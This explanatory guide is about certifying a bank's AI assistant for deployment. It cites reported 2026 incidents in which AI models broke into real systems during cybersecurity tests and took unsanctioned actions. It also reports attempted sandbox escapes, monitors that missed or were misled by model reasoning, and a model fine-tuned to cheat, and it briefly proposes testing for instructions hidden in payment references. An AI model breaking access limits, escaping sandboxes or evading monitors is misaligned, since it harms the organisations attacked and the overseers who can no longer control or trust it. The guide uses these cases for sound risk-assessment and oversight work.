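On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how its own models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

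These models were taking hacking tests, and Anthropic's were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so nine out of 43 is not an estimate of how often a deployed model attacks someone. But the incidents do show that earlier ratings left out how often a model will use its hacking ability without permission. OpenAI's cybersecurity levels, for example, rate only what a model can do.

Anthropic's earlier safety reports had described milder forms of both problems it found in the incidents. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they persisted with a task even when this could cause harm. But Anthropic concluded in September that its pre-release audits had not warned of anything this severe. It had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Its monitoring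 was also incomplete, because it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's decision to approve one version of Mythos 5 is especially relevant to the bank. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of them with extra tasks that taught it to accept failure rather than get round a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. It now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

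A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. Suppose an update raises A's advice rate from 3.4% to 5%, which would add more than 600 violations a year at full volume. If the bank tested both versions on 1,000 prompts and people marked every answer, the difference would not be statistically significant more than half the time. The bank should instead set the largest increase it would accept and approve the update only if the test rules out a larger one. To rule out an increase of half a percentage point, it would need roughly 7,000 independent prompts for each version, even if both versions scored the same in the test.

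Anthropic also changed a rating because the incidents had increased its uncertainty. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". Evidence from one model can thus weaken the support for another model's rating when the same methods produced both. If A's real advice rate were three times the prediction, the bank should also reopen the certificates of other assistants it tested the same way.

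### Two tests of recklessness, two rankings

After the incidents, Anthropic built new tests of reckless behaviour and ran them on eight of its models. In the capture-the-flag test, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data but cannot do so within the rules. In the sandbox test, the model gets a coding or data task that it cannot complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its isolated environment.

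| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture the flag | Runs with an attempted escape, sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

The correlation between the two rankings is exactly zero. Mythos 5.1 has the best result in the sandbox and the third worst in capture the flag. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models on both tests, but Sonnet 4.6 is higher in the sandbox in Anthropic's own figures. A third test, a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, did not separate the models because none of the eight carried out the attack.

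With only eight models, a true correlation as high as about 0.7 could produce this result by chance. Anthropic doubts that the tests rank its models precisely, partly because an automated auditor adapts each scenario to draw out bad behaviour. Peralice saw a similar disagreement between tests. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of obvious temptations, but it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

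These comparisons are small and cover related models, so they don't establish how well safety benchmarks agree in general. They do show that a "recklessness" score can depend heavily on the scenario used in the test. The bank shouldn't accept a supplier's good result on one such test in place of running its own, even when both tests have the same name.

### Events that should end a certificate

The bank should list in advance the events that end a certificate, so that nobody has to argue about whether a change is important once the service depends on it.

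- *A new model version.* OpenAI published separate safety tests for an October update to two existing models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The bank should repeat its own tests too, because the supplier's results don't cover its policy. It also has to check the supplier's safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a certificate that named only the model would be ambiguous.
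- *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating. In the Hugging Face simulation, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. Training on the bank's call transcripts would be far milder, but it could still change behaviour that the transcripts don't mention.
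- *A new tool or data source.* A model that can only write answers can give bad advice, but one with access to accounts can act on it.
- *New users or a new pattern of use.* If the bank opened the assistant to teenagers, its exposures and severity weights would no longer apply. Existing users can change too. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.
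- *A failed monitor.* If a certificate relies on a monitor to catch bad answers, the certificate should lapse when the monitor stops working or misses more than the bank assumed.

A change in the model can make an unchanged monitor fail. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the record of Mythos 5's most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

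The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes AISI's test of a monitor that sees only a model's actions. In the least protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. A bank that approved a new model version based on its monitor's detection rate for earlier versions could be relying on a figure that no longer applied.

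The certificate also needs an expiry date, because a gradual change in use may never trigger an event on the list. A year is too long for models that change often, such as GPT-4o, which received five major updates in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. The bank could require a new certificate for every new version and renew the certificate of an unchanged system every six months. At each renewal, it could keep the old criteria and test results, read a fresh sample of live conversations, and update the exposures.

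Anthropic did something similar with its training environments, the tasks on which its models learn. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. It required every repaired environment to be certified again before a model could train on it. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The bank should therefore have a second person review any decision to dismiss an event on its list.

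A bank needs a fallback for when a model's certificate ends. OpenAI was able to return to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours. A bank that rents its model should make sure its contract guarantees access to the last approved version, or be ready to send conversations back to its staff.

### Giving the assistant access to transfers

Suppose the bank now wants A to move money between accounts when customers ask. The model's weights stay the same, but every premise needs some new evidence.

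| Premise | What the bank must test or decide again |
|---|---|
| 1. Criteria | Write a criterion for transfers: A moves money only to the payee, and only in the amount, that the logged-in customer has confirmed. Decide whether checking a payee's name breaks the rule against revealing who is a customer. |
| 2. Violation rates | Test A's actions as well as its answers, including cases where a payment reference contains hidden instructions. Repeat the privacy and advice tests, because the new tool changes A's instructions. |
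| 3. Risk | Estimate the number of transfer requests and the cost of a wrong transfer. Revise the exposure to privacy attacks, since thieves now have more to gain. |
| 4. Combined score | Add transfers to the risk score and decide whether a payment to an unconfirmed payee should be a knock-out. |
| 5. Threshold | Set a tolerance for wrong transfers before testing. The old signature covers only disclosures and advice. |
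| 6. Deployment | Check that a monitor can stop a transfer before the money leaves, and compare the results with a small live trial. |

The bank can keep some of its earlier work. The investment criterion is still a valid interpretation of the policy, and the weight of an advice violation doesn't need to change if A can't trade. The existing certificate also remains valid for the assistant without transfers, so the bank can keep running that version while it tests the new one.

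Transfers will need more tests than disclosures did. Suppose the bank expects 200,000 transfer requests a year and will accept 20 wrong transfers, a rate of 0.01%. By the rule of three, the bank needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. After only 1,000 tests without a failure, it could not rule out almost 600 wrong transfers a year. Writing 30,000 independent requests would be much harder than marking the results, because a program can compare each transfer with the customer's request.

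The bank could instead make customers approve each transfer on a separate screen that the model does not control. If customers caught nine in ten mistakes, the threshold for A would rise to 0.1% and the number of clean tests needed would fall to about 3,000. But customers may press "approve" without reading, just as staff may come to trust a model's drafts. Before relying on this check, the bank should run a trial with volunteers, plant wrong amounts and payees, and count how many they catch.
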